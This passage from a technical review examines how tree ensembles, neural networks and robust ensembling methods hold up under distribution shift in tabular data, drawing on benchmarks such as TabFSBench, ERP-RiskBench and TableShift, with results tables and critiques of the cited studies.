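The Energy dataset contains 768 simulated buildings. Under hard shift, models trained on buildings with up to 25% glazing predicted the heating load of buildings with 40% glazing. The intervals from the tree-based models covered 2% to 4% of the true values. In a run that averaged predictions over buildings, a random forest and a boosted ensemble both predicted 22.8 kWh/m² at 40% glazing, the value they had learned at 25%, while the observed value was 25.4. The intervals, like the predictions, stayed at the level learned for 25% glazing.

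On Yacht, a set of 308 towing-tank measurements, the models learned the water resistance of hulls at low speed and predicted it at high speed, where it rises steeply. Every tree-based method that always gave an interval covered 0.00 of the test cases. Some of these methods used conformal prediction, which widens intervals according to the errors on held-out training data, but this did not help because those errors were small.

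Averages over all seven datasets are less extreme. The following table gives width and error under the hard shift, as fractions of the label's full range.

| Method | Coverage, no shift | Coverage, soft shift | Coverage, hard shift | Interval width | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest (quantile) | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.186 |
| LightGBM (quantile) | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.190 |
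| NGBoost, boosted trees that predict a mean and a spread | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.185 |
| LightGBM with conformal widening | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.190 |
| Five neural networks | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.362 |
| Gaussian process | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.209 |
| Gaussian process with conformal widening | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.214 |

The forest's performance barely dropped under soft shift, which fits the theory that averaging works while every region of the data still has training rows. However, its coverage was lower for some groups of rows, averaging 0.87 in the worst-covered group.

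Gaussian processes had the highest coverage under hard shift, but only with wide intervals. A Gaussian process predicts from similar training rows and becomes less certain farther from them, at a rate that depends on its kernel, the function that measures similarity. On ship turbine data, the default kernel's intervals covered every test row but were twice as wide as the label's full range, too wide to be informative. Tuning on the training data led to a different kernel, which lowered coverage to 0.80 with intervals still 1.39 times the range. On the Energy dataset, the same tuning raised coverage from 0.08 to 0.48. Even the conformal version covered only 0.32 of the Yacht cases.

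The tree methods had the lowest coverage but also the smallest average prediction errors under hard shift. Averaged over seven datasets, the networks' error was about twice that of the trees. The trees' constant prediction is wrong by however much the label has moved, while a neural network can continue a trend that does not hold and miss by more. On the Energy dataset the trend did hold, and the five networks predicted 24.5, much closer to the actual 25.4 than the trees' 22.8.

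The networks' disagreement was still useful because their intervals were wider where their errors were larger (median correlation 0.65), although the intervals were too narrow overall. For the forest and the LightGBM quantile model, the correlation was only 0.22 to 0.23, so multiplying the interval widths by a constant factor could not fix them.

Trees did better when the inputs resembled the training data but their relationship to the target changed. On the engine data with a new fault type and the air-quality data from a later season, average coverage across methods was 0.81, compared with 0.46 on the five extrapolation datasets. The random forest had the best combined score for width and coverage on both. Gaussian processes did worst on the air-quality data, with coverage of 0.71 to 0.72. The air-quality dataset is the only one of the seven with field measurements over time, so this result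 suggests that the extrapolation ranking may not apply to slow drift.

Seven datasets are too few to rank the methods. Lawal and colleagues found no systematic difference between the methods at any level of shift. They also found that tuning on training data improved results on unshifted and softly shifted test rows but not on hard-shifted ones, where the tuned settings beat the defaults in 49% of cases. The weights chosen in post-hoc ensembling probably have the same limitation.

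### Changed inputs and a changed rule

A synthetic data generator can separate covariate shift from concept shift more cleanly than any real dataset. *CaDrift* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) generates data from causal graphs, in which each feature depends on its parent features through a formula or a small model. Changing the distribution of the features at the top of the graph produces a covariate shift, while changing how the label depends on its parents produces a concept shift. Swapping the labels of two classes produces a severe concept shift.

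One stream has 2,500 rows, five features and four classes, and its distribution changes abruptly every 500 rows. First the mean of one input changes, then the rule that assigns classes changes, then two classes swap, and finally the rule changes again. Seven learners predicted each row before learning from its label. Their accuracy over a sliding window of 100 rows dropped after the concept shifts but showed no visible drop after the covariate shift at row 500, either in this stream or in a second one with a covariate shift at the same point.

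Barboza and colleagues call this the expected behaviour because covariate shift leaves the causal relationships intact. But intact relationships don't guarantee stable accuracy, since the lender's model also lost accuracy under covariate shift. The result more likely occurred because the new region in these streams was no harder to predict and the learners kept updating. In their separate regression experiment, the average error changed visibly right after covariate shifts. The two classification streams therefore can't establish that covariate shift is harmless to a frozen ensemble.

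On the first stream, an adaptive random forest, which replaces trees when their errors suggest drift, averaged 87.8% accuracy. A single tree that only keeps growing averaged 59.1%, and a version of TabPFN that reads the latest 1,000 labelled rows averaged 68.8%. TabPFN was ahead before the first rule change, then fell behind because each rule lasted only 500 rows, so half of its window was out of date. On a longer stream with ten features, TabPFN scored 86.0% and the forest scored 67.0%.

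Late and missing labels hurt the forest less than TabPFN. When labels arrived 100 rows late and half never arrived, the forest's average score over 11 streams (eight from the generator and three from older generators) fell from 77.8% to 72.1%, while TabPFN's fell from 76.2% to 60.2%.

To test whether the artificial shifts were realistic, Barboza and colleagues measured how far the joint distribution of features and labels moved between batches. The distances were closer to those in two real datasets, on electricity and weather, than the distances from older generators were. This is evidence that the shifts are realistic in size, but weaker evidence that they are realistic in form, since rules in practice may not change abruptly every 500 rows.

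### Deleted columns and corrupted values

A feature shift is easier to create because the experimenter only has to delete columns from the test rows. For *TabFSBench*, Cheng and colleagues trained 24 models on 12 datasets of 150 to about 84,000 rows, then removed growing shares of the columns. They filled in the missing values as users normally would and averaged the scores over up to 10,000 random choices of columns. On the four datasets with two classes, accuracy fell as follows, relative to the same model's accuracy with all columns.

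| Model | Loss, 20% removed | Loss, 40% removed | Loss, 80% removed | Rank, all columns | Rank, 40% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 3.5% | 10.5% | 23.8% | 2 | 4 |
| LightGBM | 6.5% | 19.2% | 31.0% | 5 | 21 |
| XGBoost | 7.6% | 21.8% | 32.8% | 3 | 23 |
| TabPFN (2023 version) | 4.8% | 11.8% | 23.5% | 7 | 13 |
| Plain neural network | 2.4% | 6.2% | 18.5% | 13 | 7 |
| NODE, a neural network made of soft decision trees | 0.9% | 3.1% | 10.9% | 22 | 20 |

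Boosted trees varied in robustness. When 40% of the columns were missing, CatBoost lost about half as much performance as XGBoost and remained one of the best models. NODE lost very little, but it was among the least accurate models before the shift, so its small loss was not a reason to choose it. The benchmark includes no random forest, so it provides no evidence about bagging.

On regression tasks, removing 40% of the columns raised the typical error of the three boosted models by 59% to 64%, compared with 8% for the plain neural network. The boosted models still ranked first, third and fourth of 20 because they had started with much smaller errors. A user who has to keep one model through a sensor failure would therefore have done better with boosted trees.

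The loss was larger when the removed columns were more closely related to the label (correlation 0.74), so a lender could roughly estimate the danger in advance by checking how much the label depends on each column. However, preserving the important columns is not always enough. *Are Tabular Foundation Models Robust to Realistic Query Distribution Shifts* (2026) reports tests on six gut-bacteria datasets that left the labelled rows and the most informative bacteria intact and changed only other values in the rows to predict. The tests removed abundant but uninformative bacteria, turned more values into zeros, or replaced zeros with false positive readings. Every change lowered performance, and false readings lowered it most.

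### New kinds of fraud and the choice of test rows

*ERP-RiskBench* (Mishra, 2026) tests several of these shifts on the task of detecting fraud and rule violations in company purchasing and payment records. The data include a real log of 251,734 purchasing records, 3.8% of them risky, and 500,000 synthetic records with six kinds of violation, such as duplicating an invoice or splitting a purchase to stay below an approval limit. The main model is a stacking ensemble in which a logistic regression combines the predictions of XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost and a random forest. The score is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for random guessing, and remains informative when risky cases are rare.

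When Mishra added types of fraud absent from the training data, every model caught a smaller share of the risky cases. The stacking ensemble lost about 0.09 in MCC, the least of any model. With 15% of values missing, LightGBM and CatBoost lost very little, which Mishra credits to their built-in handling of missing values. *TabFSBench* filled every gap with a mean, so LightGBM could not use its own handling, and it also removed entire columns. The two results are therefore compatible and suggest that leaving a gap blank may be safer than filling it. Mishra's comparison with neural networks is less fair, because one of them needs complete rows and had no method for filling gaps.

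Mishra simulated drift as a covariate shift in monetary amounts, vendor mix and processing times. The table compares the two best-performing models.

| Data | Stacking, MCC | LightGBM, MCC | Lead of stacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real purchasing log | 0.651 | 0.634 | 0.017 |
| Synthetic purchasing records | 0.674 | 0.658 | 0.016 |
| Simulated drift | 0.562 | 0.548 | 0.014 |

Compared with the synthetic records, the drift lowered the stacking ensemble's score by 0.112 and LightGBM's by 0.110. Compared with the real log, it lowered them by 0.089 and 0.086. Stacking was slightly better throughout, but its score fell as much as LightGBM's under this drift, and its lead was smaller than the variation between test folds, which was about 0.03. Mishra reports that stacking was significantly better than every other model on the real log, with p-values as low as 0.008. The test as described compares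 five pairs of scores, for which the smallest possible p-value is 0.031, so p-values that low can't be right.

Mishra warns that real shifts may differ from the simulated ones in kind and size. The study also compares two ways of choosing test rows, without simulating a shift. The main protocol tests on later records and keeps all records from the same vendor or purchase order in a single fold, so the models aren't tested on vendors they were trained on. A random split, which ignores time and vendor, raised the MCC of the best models on the real purchasing log by 0.08 to 0.12, about as much as the simulated drift lowered it.

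## Ensembles designed to be diverse or robust

Mishra's stacking ensemble lost as much performance under simulated drift as LightGBM did on its own. Its members all learned from the same columns, and its combining model weighted them for accuracy on the pre-drift data. Several newer designs aim for robustness directly by choosing members that rely on different columns, sampling trees from the whole range of good ones, or setting the weights so that error grows slowly as the data change. These ensembles are not updated after deployment, so they need no new labels.

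An ensemble designed to be diverse or robust can outperform other models on shifted data because it loses less accuracy under the shift, or only because it was more accurate to begin with. Telling which is the case requires scores on both the original and the shifted data.

### Voting among models that rely on different columns

Many different models often predict the same data about equally well. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. Zuin and Veloso (2025), in *A 6 or a 9?*, use the effect to build ensembles. They reason that if drift affects only a few columns, models that rely on other columns will stay accurate. Their method works as follows:

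1. Train a large number of decision trees, 100,000 in most of the experiments, each on a small random subset of the columns.
2. Choose a reference model, such as a tree trained on all the columns, and discard every tree whose error exceeds the reference's by more than a set margin. The share of trees that remain is the Rashomon ratio.
3. Measure how much each column contributes to each remaining tree's predictions, and group trees with similar profiles.
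4. Take the most central tree of each group as its representative. Add columns to it, up to a maximum, choosing those that most reduce the ensemble's error without moving the tree into another group.
5. Add random noise to held-out rows, and prefer representatives whose predictions on the noisy rows differ.
6. Let the representatives vote. The share of votes for "defaults", say, is the predicted probability of default.

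The contributions in the third step are SHAP values (Shapley additive explanations), which come from game theory. SHAP takes the difference between a model's prediction for one row and its average prediction, and divides it among the columns. Suppose a lender's model predicts a 20% chance of default on average and 60% for one applicant. Knowing only the applicant's group would raise the prediction from 20% to 30%, and knowing only the income would raise it to 40%. The group adds 10 percentage points if it comes first and 20 if it comes after income, so its SHAP value is the average, 15 points. Income adds 20 or 30 points, so its value is 25. The two values sum to the 40-point difference. SHAP profiles can distinguish two trees that make the same predictions from different columns, which comparing their predictions cannot do.

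Random subsets of columns help only if some of them contain the columns that work together. Zuin and Veloso calculate that if a good tree needs four particular columns out of 100, and each tree uses four to ten columns, about 60,000 trees give a 95% chance that at least one contains all four. With 500 columns, the same formula gives about 37 million trees.

### Accuracy before any shift

The first comparison used nine public datasets without distribution shift. The table gives the average ROC AUC over ten runs. In this comparison, a trained model rather than a vote combined the members' predictions.

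| Dataset | Rashomon ratio | Rashomon ensemble | Random forest | CatBoost | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APS (truck component failures) | 12.4% | 0.911 | 0.869 | 0.888 | 0.888 |
| Hospital readmission | 17.4% | 0.618 | 0.599 | 0.619 | 0.619 |
| Heart disease | 50.3% | 0.839 | 0.826 | 0.834 | 0.834 |
| Nursery applications | 83.2% | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| WDBC (breast tumours) | 21.5% | 0.974 | 0.967 | 0.974 | 0.975 |
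| Wine quality | 8.9% | 0.805 | 0.802 | 0.782 | 0.804 |
| MAGIC (simulated telescope signals) | 19.4% | 0.848 | 0.857 | 0.850 | 0.897 |
| MADELON (artificial) | under 0.5% | 0.746 | 0.694 | 0.852 | 0.852 |
| Speed Dating | under 0.5% | 0.632 | 0.630 | 0.668 | 0.801 |

The Rashomon ensemble was clearly ahead only on APS. No method was tuned, and no ensemble had more than 50 trees. The small number of trees probably hurt the performance of the boosted ensembles, which usually have hundreds.

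The method failed on MADELON and Speed Dating. Zuin and Veloso attribute this to a shortage of good models, because fewer than 500 of the 100,000 sampled trees matched the tree trained on all columns. With so few to choose from, the groups were not representative and their members predicted poorly. MADELON hides a five-dimensional pattern among about 500 columns, so the sampling formula suggests that a random subset of columns would seldom contain enough of it. A user can detect a shortage of good models before deployment by computing the Rashomon ratio, but a high ratio does not guarantee good performance. On MAGIC, almost a fifth of the trees qualified, yet the ensemble trailed the best rival by 0.049.

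### Tests with noise and shuffled values

Zuin and Veloso ran two shift tests on five of these datasets: APS, Heart disease, MAGIC, Nursery and WDBC. In one test they added Gaussian noise to the features, with a variance of 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 or 2.0. In the other they shuffled 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the feature values. They repeated each test 30 times and compared the Rashomon ensemble's average AUC with that of a random forest, LightGBM and CatBoost. The Rashomon ensemble had the highest average AUC in most cases.

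The MAGIC result is the most informative because the ensemble was slightly behind the forest and CatBoost before the shift, so its lead under noise can't come from better base accuracy. On APS, the ensemble was already ahead before the shift.

However, two features of the design favour the Rashomon ensemble. The five datasets do not include MADELON or Speed Dating, so the tests cover only problems with many good trees. The method also uses Gaussian noise to choose its members, and one of the two tests applies Gaussian noise. A kind of shift not used in the selection would be a harder test.

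Neither test is a pure covariate shift, because the labels stay the same while the features change. In the lender example at the 80/20 mix, the default rate is 10% in group A and 60% in group B. If half of the entries in the group column are shuffled, half of the applicants recorded as B are a random draw from everyone, with a default rate of 20%. The default rate among recorded B applicants falls from 60% to 40%, and among recorded A applicants it rises from 10% to 15%. The column still contains 80% A and 20% B, so with this single feature the change is a pure concept shift. The frozen model still predicts "defaults" for B, although most applicants recorded as B now repay, and its accuracy falls from 0.84 to 0.76. Predicting "repays" for everyone would give 0.80.

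Adding noise to a feature changes both P(x) and P(y|x). Suppose a feature is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the label is 1 whenever the feature is positive. Noise spreads out the recorded values and makes the label uncertain for any recorded value. The best possible accuracy falls from 100% to about 82% at a noise variance of 0.4 and to about 70% at 2.0. No design can recover this loss from that column alone, but an ensemble that uses several related columns can recover some of it, because the noise is independent across columns.

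Training ensemble members on different columns narrows the shift gap mainly when only a few columns drift. For example, if five trees use separate columns, are each right 80% of the time and make independent errors, their majority vote is right 94% of the time. If one tree's columns become useless and its accuracy falls to 50%, the vote is still right 90% of the time, a loss of under 5 points, while that tree alone loses 30. But if noise in every column lowers all five trees to 70%, the vote falls to 84%, a loss of about 10 points, the same as for each tree.

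### A different hospital and a later wave of infection

Zuin and Veloso also trained models on 453 COVID-19 patients at one Brazilian hospital to predict deaths 20 days ahead, and tested them on 4,018 patients at another. The reference model, a single tree using all columns, had an average AUC of 0.90, and 2,554 of the 100,000 sampled trees were good enough to keep. In a second experiment, they trained on 154 Alzheimer's examinations from a geriatrics department and tested on 166 from a neurology department, whose patients included younger people.

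The chosen trees performed about equally well on the training data but unpredictably on the new data. In both experiments, the simple vote beat both its best member and a stack of the same trees. The stack learned its weights from the training hospital's data, and those weights did not carry over. Equal votes may therefore be safer than learned weights for an ensemble that will be used on another population, although the evidence is two small medical datasets.

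Because the members were equally good to begin with, the vote's lead over them came from combining them. It is less clear whether deliberately making them diverse helped. Testing that would require comparing the vote with a vote among good trees picked at random. Zuin and Veloso made a similar comparison, but only on MAGIC and without shift. There, ensembles picked at random from the whole set performed worse than the full method.

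In a larger study, Zuin and Veloso used 809,254 blood counts from 2020 and 2021 to predict COVID-19 test results. Of 100,000 sampled models, 47,708 reached an AUC of 0.81, the minimum they had taken from earlier work, and the finished ensemble reached 0.917. They trained one version on data up to June 2020 and another on data up to October, then followed the weekly AUC of both until March 2021, through Brazil's second wave and the arrival of the P.1 variant. The June version deteriorated during the second wave, while the October version held its performance.

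Both versions were built with the same method, so the difference in their results came from the four extra months of labelled data. Zuin and Veloso also conclude that the data before October already represented the later months well. The ensemble therefore maintained its performance where there was little shift and got worse where there was more.

The choice of training cases mattered too. Zuin and Veloso tested whether models trained only on COVID-19 data could distinguish the disease from other respiratory infections. They used 11,116 blood counts from 2019, from patients with confirmed results for influenza and other viruses, so every prediction should have been negative. The models failed, but adding other viruses to the training data improved the results.

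### Disagreement as a warning

A vote also shows how much the members agree. In the two hospital experiments, accuracy was close to 100% when the members agreed and close to random guessing when they split evenly. Zuin and Veloso propose using disagreement as a warning, reasoning that models with different explanations should agree only on data that resemble the training set.

Disagreement among an ensemble's members, also called ambiguity, is an unreliable warning of distribution shift. Even splits are also associated with low accuracy on ordinary data, so they cannot show whether a row is unfamiliar or only hard. Disagreement also cannot reveal pure concept shift, which changes how the label depends on the features but leaves the members' predictions unchanged.

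A study of Brazilian electricity demand shows both the use and the limit of measuring disagreement between models. Zuin and Veloso's models predicted daily consumption from weather and calendar data for 2014 to 2018. Disagreement, measured as the standard deviation of the members' predictions divided by their mean, rose from 0.04 in 2019 to 0.14 in May 2020. Zuin and Veloso interpret the rise as a sign of unusual weather, months before a record heatwave in October. From April to June 2020, consumption was also 8.9% below the prediction, which they link to pandemic restrictions. The models had no information about restrictions, so the lockdown itself could not have made them disagree, and its effect could be detected only from actual consumption.

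When outcomes arrive, even slowly, updating an ensemble's weights can work better than keeping them fixed. Zuin and Veloso ranked 31,355 hospital bills for a Brazilian health insurer by how likely they were to contain errors. Their ensemble combined different methods, including XGBoost, LightGBM and autoencoders (neural networks that compress data and flag what they cannot reconstruct). Auditors would have had to check 14,190 bills to find 90% of the recoverable money under an equal vote, but 10,219 when the weights shifted towards models that had done well on audited bills. A perfect ranking would have required 2,178.

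### Trees sampled by a generative model

A Rashomon ensemble starts from ordinary trees, which choose their splits one at a time. Mahfoud, Boukachab and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Decision Trees as Amortized Structure Inference*, instead train a neural network to build whole trees. Their method, DT-GFN, uses a generative flow network, which learns to construct objects step by step so that it produces each one with a probability proportional to a score. Here the score is the posterior probability of the tree, which multiplies how well the tree explains the training labels by a penalty for size:

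score(T) ∝ P(labels | features, T) · e^(−βn)

The variable n is the number of splits in the tree, and β sets the strength of the penalty. In the experiments, β is the logarithm of four times the number of features. With eight features, an extra split raises a tree's posterior probability only if it makes the labels more than 32 times as probable. DT-GFN samples up to 1,000 trees and averages their predictions, weighting each tree by its posterior probability.

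Judging whole trees helps when columns matter only in combination. Suppose the label is 1 when exactly one of two yes-no features is "yes". Neither feature predicts the label on its own, so a tree built one split at a time gains nothing from splitting on either one first and may start with an irrelevant column. On 1,000 rows of such data, a random forest's accuracy fell as Mahfoud and colleagues added irrelevant columns, while DT-GFN's stayed at 100%. This is an improvement in base accuracy, not in robustness to shift.

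They tested robustness on the Pima diabetes dataset, which has 768 patients and eight features. For one shift, they trained on patients with a body mass index (BMI) below 30 and tested on those with a higher BMI. For the other, they trained on patients aged 29 or younger and tested on older ones. All the tree ensembles in the table had 1,000 trees.

| Model | BMI: ID accuracy | BMI: OOD accuracy | BMI: shift gap | Age: ID accuracy | Age: OOD accuracy | Age: shift gap |
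|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DT-GFN | 0.940 | 0.755 | 0.185 | 0.925 | 0.700 | 0.225 |
| Random forest | 0.803 | 0.637 | 0.166 | 0.863 | 0.660 | 0.203 |
| XGBoost | 0.770 | 0.598 | 0.172 | 0.788 | 0.610 | 0.178 |
| CatBoost | 0.803 | 0.606 | 0.197 | 0.838 | 0.645 | 0.193 |
| LightGBM | 0.803 | 0.590 | 0.213 | 0.825 | 0.624 | 0.201 |
| TabTransformer, a neural network | 0.771 | 0.620 | 0.151 | 0.825 | 0.559 | 0.266 |

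DT-GFN had the highest accuracy on the shifted patients, but its lead over the random forest shrank from 14 points to 12 under the BMI shift and from 6 to 4 under the age shift. Its lead therefore came entirely from its higher accuracy on unshifted data.

That base accuracy is uncertain. Mahfoud and colleagues used a single split of the data, with only 60 in-distribution test patients for BMI and 80 for age. With 60 patients, an accuracy near 0.80 has a margin of error of about 10 points. An accuracy of 0.94 isn't possible with 60 patients (56 correct gives 0.933 and 57 gives 0.95), so that figure may be an average or a mistake. DT-GFN's 14-point lead on diabetes is also out of line with its results on four other small datasets, with five splits each. On those, it was at most 1.3 points more accurate than the best forest or boosted ensemble, and on two of them it was slightly behind.

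The shifted test sets are larger, at 465 and 372 patients. The 12-point lead there is too big to be due to chance in which patients were tested, but the 4-point lead could easily be. Some of every model's drop in accuracy is also unavoidable, because diabetes is more common among older and heavier people, so the "no diabetes" majority that makes accuracy high in the training group is smaller.

DT-GFN's accuracy rose on both familiar and shifted patients as the ensemble grew from 100 to 500 and 1,000 trees. Mahfoud and colleagues trained a separate network for each size, and trained the networks for larger ensembles on more sampled trees. The improvement could therefore come from better training, from averaging more trees, or from both.

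### Weights chosen for stability

Post-hoc ensembling usually picks the weights that do best on validation data, which may suit only the old distribution. The Robust Satisficing Ensemble, which Cetinkaya, Agirman and Tekin (2026), in *Robust Satisficing Ensemble*, propose, takes trained models as given and looks for weights whose error grows slowly as the label frequencies change. The user sets a target error τ, somewhat above the lowest error achievable on the old data. The method then minimises the ensemble's fragility κ, which is the smallest number that satisfies

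R(w, q) ≤ τ + κ · D(q, q_ref)

for every possible set of label frequencies q. R(w, q) is the error of the ensemble with weights w, q_ref is the old set of label frequencies, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q is from q_ref and is zero when they are equal. Fragility is thus the largest excess over the target per unit of shift.

The lender's data had 20% defaulters. Suppose two sets of weights give these squared errors, and the target is 0.20:

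| Weights | Error on repayers | Error on defaulters | Error at 20% defaults | Error at 50% defaults | Fragility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.325 | 0.70 |
| Q | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.225 | 0.11 |

Ordinary post-hoc ensembling would choose P because it is more accurate at the old default rate. The robust method chooses Q, which also meets the target and deteriorates much more slowly if defaults become common.

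To find such weights, the algorithm computes the error on each class, finds the label frequencies that give the current weights the highest error, and refits the weights for those frequencies. It repeats this until the weights converge. Because squared error is a quadratic function of the weights, the algorithm doesn't need the individual rows again once it has computed a few averages per class.

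Cetinkaya and colleagues tested the method on five text datasets and no tables. The datasets are film reviews, questions to classify by type, online comments, news headlines, and strings of noise containing one letter to find. The ensemble members were eight language models. The table shows accuracy on the reviews (SST-5) and questions (TREC), first with the normal mix of classes and then with only the class that was hardest for the members.

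| Weighting | SST-5, normal mix | SST-5, hardest class only | Shift gap | TREC, normal mix | TREC, hardest class only | Shift gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust satisficing | 48.0% | 36.3% | 11.7 | 77.6% | 72.0% | 5.6 |
| Group DRO | 50.0% | 32.5% | 17.5 | 77.5% | 69.9% | 7.6 |
| Lowest average loss | 52.9% | 28.3% | 24.6 | 78.5% | 67.1% | 11.4 |
| Equal weights | 52.1% | 25.1% | 27.0 | 77.6% | 61.7% | 15.9 |
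| Best member on the hardest TREC class (GPT-OSS-20B) | 48.8% | 35.2% | 13.6 | 70.6% | 70.0% | 0.6 |

Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) fits weights to the worst-off group, and Gardner and colleagues include it among the robust-training methods they tried on tables. Robust satisficing gained by narrowing the gap, whereas DT-GFN gained by starting from a higher score. Compared with weights fitted for the lowest average loss, robust satisficing lost about 5 points of accuracy on the normal mix of reviews and gained 8 on the hardest class, so it must have misclassified more of the other reviews. A lender would face the same trade-off, since catching more defaulters would mean rejecting more good borrowers.

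On the reviews, much of the benefit seems to come from relying on one stable member, GPT-OSS-20B. Alone, it was slightly more accurate than the ensemble on the normal mix (48.8% against 48.0%) and only about one point less accurate on the hardest class. On the questions, the ensemble beat GPT-OSS-20B with either mix. The comparison with rival methods is somewhat uneven, because Cetinkaya and colleagues set the target τ separately for each dataset but kept the rivals at fixed settings.

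The gain was much smaller under a natural shift. With weights fitted to headlines from 2012 to 2015 and tested on those from 2016 to 2018, the method reached 78.8% accuracy, compared with 78.4% for the next best method and 78.1% for weights that minimized average loss. This test contained little harmful drift, as every weighting method was more accurate in 2018 than in 2016.

The algorithm needs only the members' predicted probabilities, so a modeller can apply it to a library of forests, boosted trees and networks. Its guarantee, however, assumes label shift, with P(x|y) unchanged. Cetinkaya and colleagues extend it to groups whose proportions change while the data within each group stay the same. This would cover the lender's move from 20% to 80% group B, but not a rise in the default rate within group A.

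### Hybrids and searches for varied members

Other designs for tabular data seek diversity by combining different kinds of model. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes hybrids that combine tree structures with the training methods of neural networks. A prominent example is NODE, which lost little accuracy in the column-deletion tests but had low accuracy to begin with. Without shift, GRANDE, an ensemble of trees trained by gradient descent, was the best method on MAGIC (0.897) and Speed Dating (0.801) in the table above.

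*HAPEns* (Maier and Purucker, 2026) is a post-hoc ensembling method that maintains a diverse set of candidate ensembles. It arranges them in a grid by how strongly their members' errors correlate and how much memory they use, keeps the most accurate ensemble in each cell, and creates new candidates by combining and altering those it kept. On 83 tabular classification datasets, with a library of 1,530 model configurations, this gave better trade-offs between accuracy and hardware use than the usual greedy selection. The main results concern hardware use, so they do not show that ensembles with less correlated errors perform better under shift.

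*Distribution Shift Aware Neural Tabular Learning* (Ying, Gong and colleagues, 2025) addresses shift in tables by averaging inside one model. Its method, SAFT, uses a neural network to turn the original columns into new features for a predictor. SAFT reweights the training rows to make the learned representations less correlated, averages several near-optimal representations, and normalises the data to bring the training and test distributions closer together. Ying and colleagues report that it consistently outperforms earlier methods under a range of real shifts. Because SAFT combines three mechanisms, the overall result does not show how much of the gain comes from averaging.

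## Benchmarks with real shifts between populations

Researchers who create a shift themselves know what changed, but not whether such changes happen in practice. They can instead train models on one real population and test them on another. TableShift (Gardner et al., 2023) was the first large benchmark of this kind for tables. It has 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks, built from public data on finance, education, public policy, health care and elections.

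For each task, the benchmark holds out one population, such as a region or a group of schools, and trains on the others. It compares 19 methods: XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost, a plain neural network, five networks designed for tables, and ten methods that train for robustness. Each method had 100 tuning trials, and the settings with the highest accuracy on validation rows from the training populations were kept. The held-out population played no part in this choice, as in a real deployment where outcomes are not yet known. The benchmark contains no random forests and no stacked or post-hoc ensembles.

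The table gives the accuracy loss of XGBoost or LightGBM, whichever did better on the validation rows. The last column gives the accuracy loss of a baseline that always guesses the more common label in the training population.

| Prediction | Held-out population | Loss of boosted trees (points) | Positive labels, training → held-out | Loss of a constant guess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next answer correct in a tutoring program (ASSISTments) | 10 schools | 34.5 | 69.5% → 43.7% | 25.8 |
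| Seriously late payment on a home-equity credit line (HELOC) | Applicants with a risk score below 63 | 22.6 | 25.5% → 56.9% | 31.4 |
| Public health insurance, low-income people | People with disabilities | 14.5 | 22.4% → 63.6% | 41.2 |
| Low degree-completion rate at a college (College Scorecard) | Six types of institution, such as art schools | 11.2 | 12.7% → 31.1% | 18.4 |
| Death in hospital, intensive-care patients | Medicare and Medicaid patients | 6.3 | 8.5% → 12.4% | 3.9 |
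| Sepsis within six hours | Patients in intensive care for over 47 hours | 6.1 | 1.2% → 7.5% | 6.3 |
| Readmission of diabetic patients | Patients admitted through the emergency room | 5.9 | 41.6% → 49.4% | 7.8 |
| High blood lead in children (Childhood Lead) | Poorer households | 5.1 | 2.9% → 8.0% | 5.1 |
| Diabetes | Everyone except non-Hispanic white people | 4.5 | 12.7% → 17.4% | 4.7 |
| Hypertension | Overweight and obese people | 4.4 | 40.2% → 58.4% | 18.2 |
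| Long intensive-care stay | Medicare patients | 3.4 | 39.8% → 45.6% | 5.8 |
| Voting in a presidential election | Southern states | 2.6 | 80.4% → 75.4% | 5.0 |
| Food stamps | One southern region | 2.4 | 19.1% → 22.0% | 2.9 |
| Unemployment | People without a high-school education | 1.3 | 3.4% → 5.2% | 1.8 |
| Income above $56,000 | New England | 1.3 | 32.1% → 39.8% | 7.7 |

Gardner and colleagues included a task only if tuned boosted trees lost accuracy on it, so these losses do not show how often a change of population harms a model. Where no split was the obvious choice, they tried several and kept the one with the largest loss. They first split the sepsis data by hospital, found no loss, and split by length of stay instead. Choosing tasks this way also puts XGBoost and LightGBM at a disadvantage, because they were the boosted trees used to make the selection.

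### Losses that follow the label frequencies

Across tasks and methods, the shift gap was larger where the label frequency had changed more (correlation 0.71). A regression on a model's ID accuracy and the change in label frequency explained 99% of the variation in OOD accuracy. Gardner and colleagues therefore suggest that better robustness to label shift might reduce the gaps. However, the methods they tested that were designed for label shift did not reduce the gaps, and often lowered accuracy on both populations.

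Part of this correlation follows directly from changes in label frequency. In all 15 tasks, the more common label in the training population makes up a smaller share of the held-out one, so always predicting that label loses accuracy equal to the drop in its share. Some of the tuned models did no better than this constant guess. On Childhood Lead, all 12 methods that could run scored 97.1% on the training population and 92.0% on the held-out one, the same as predicting "not high" for every child. On the sepsis task, every method except LightGBM matched the constant guess on both populations. On HELOC, eight of 12 did, including XGBoost. The gaps on these tasks measure how the label frequencies changed and give almost no information about how the models handle shift.

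The HELOC figure in the table is also unusual. It comes from LightGBM, which correctly predicted 64.7% of the test rows from the training population, less than the 74.5% that a constant guess gets right. There are only 278 of these test rows, and only 278 validation rows were used to choose the settings.

On ASSISTments, the accuracy of the boosted trees fell about 9 points more than the accuracy of a constant guess would have. At the ten new schools they were right only 59% of the time, while always predicting an incorrect student answer would have been right 56% of the time. The models had trained on about 700 other schools, so variety in the training data was not enough to prevent this drop.

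### Boosted trees against networks and robust training

Gardner and colleagues found that no method consistently beat the three boosted ensembles, with or without shift. To compare methods across tasks, they divided each method's OOD accuracy by the highest OOD accuracy any method reached on that task, then averaged the ratios. CatBoost averaged 0.994 and had the steadiest results. The next best, a neural network called FT-Transformer, averaged 0.968, and XGBoost and LightGBM both averaged 0.964.

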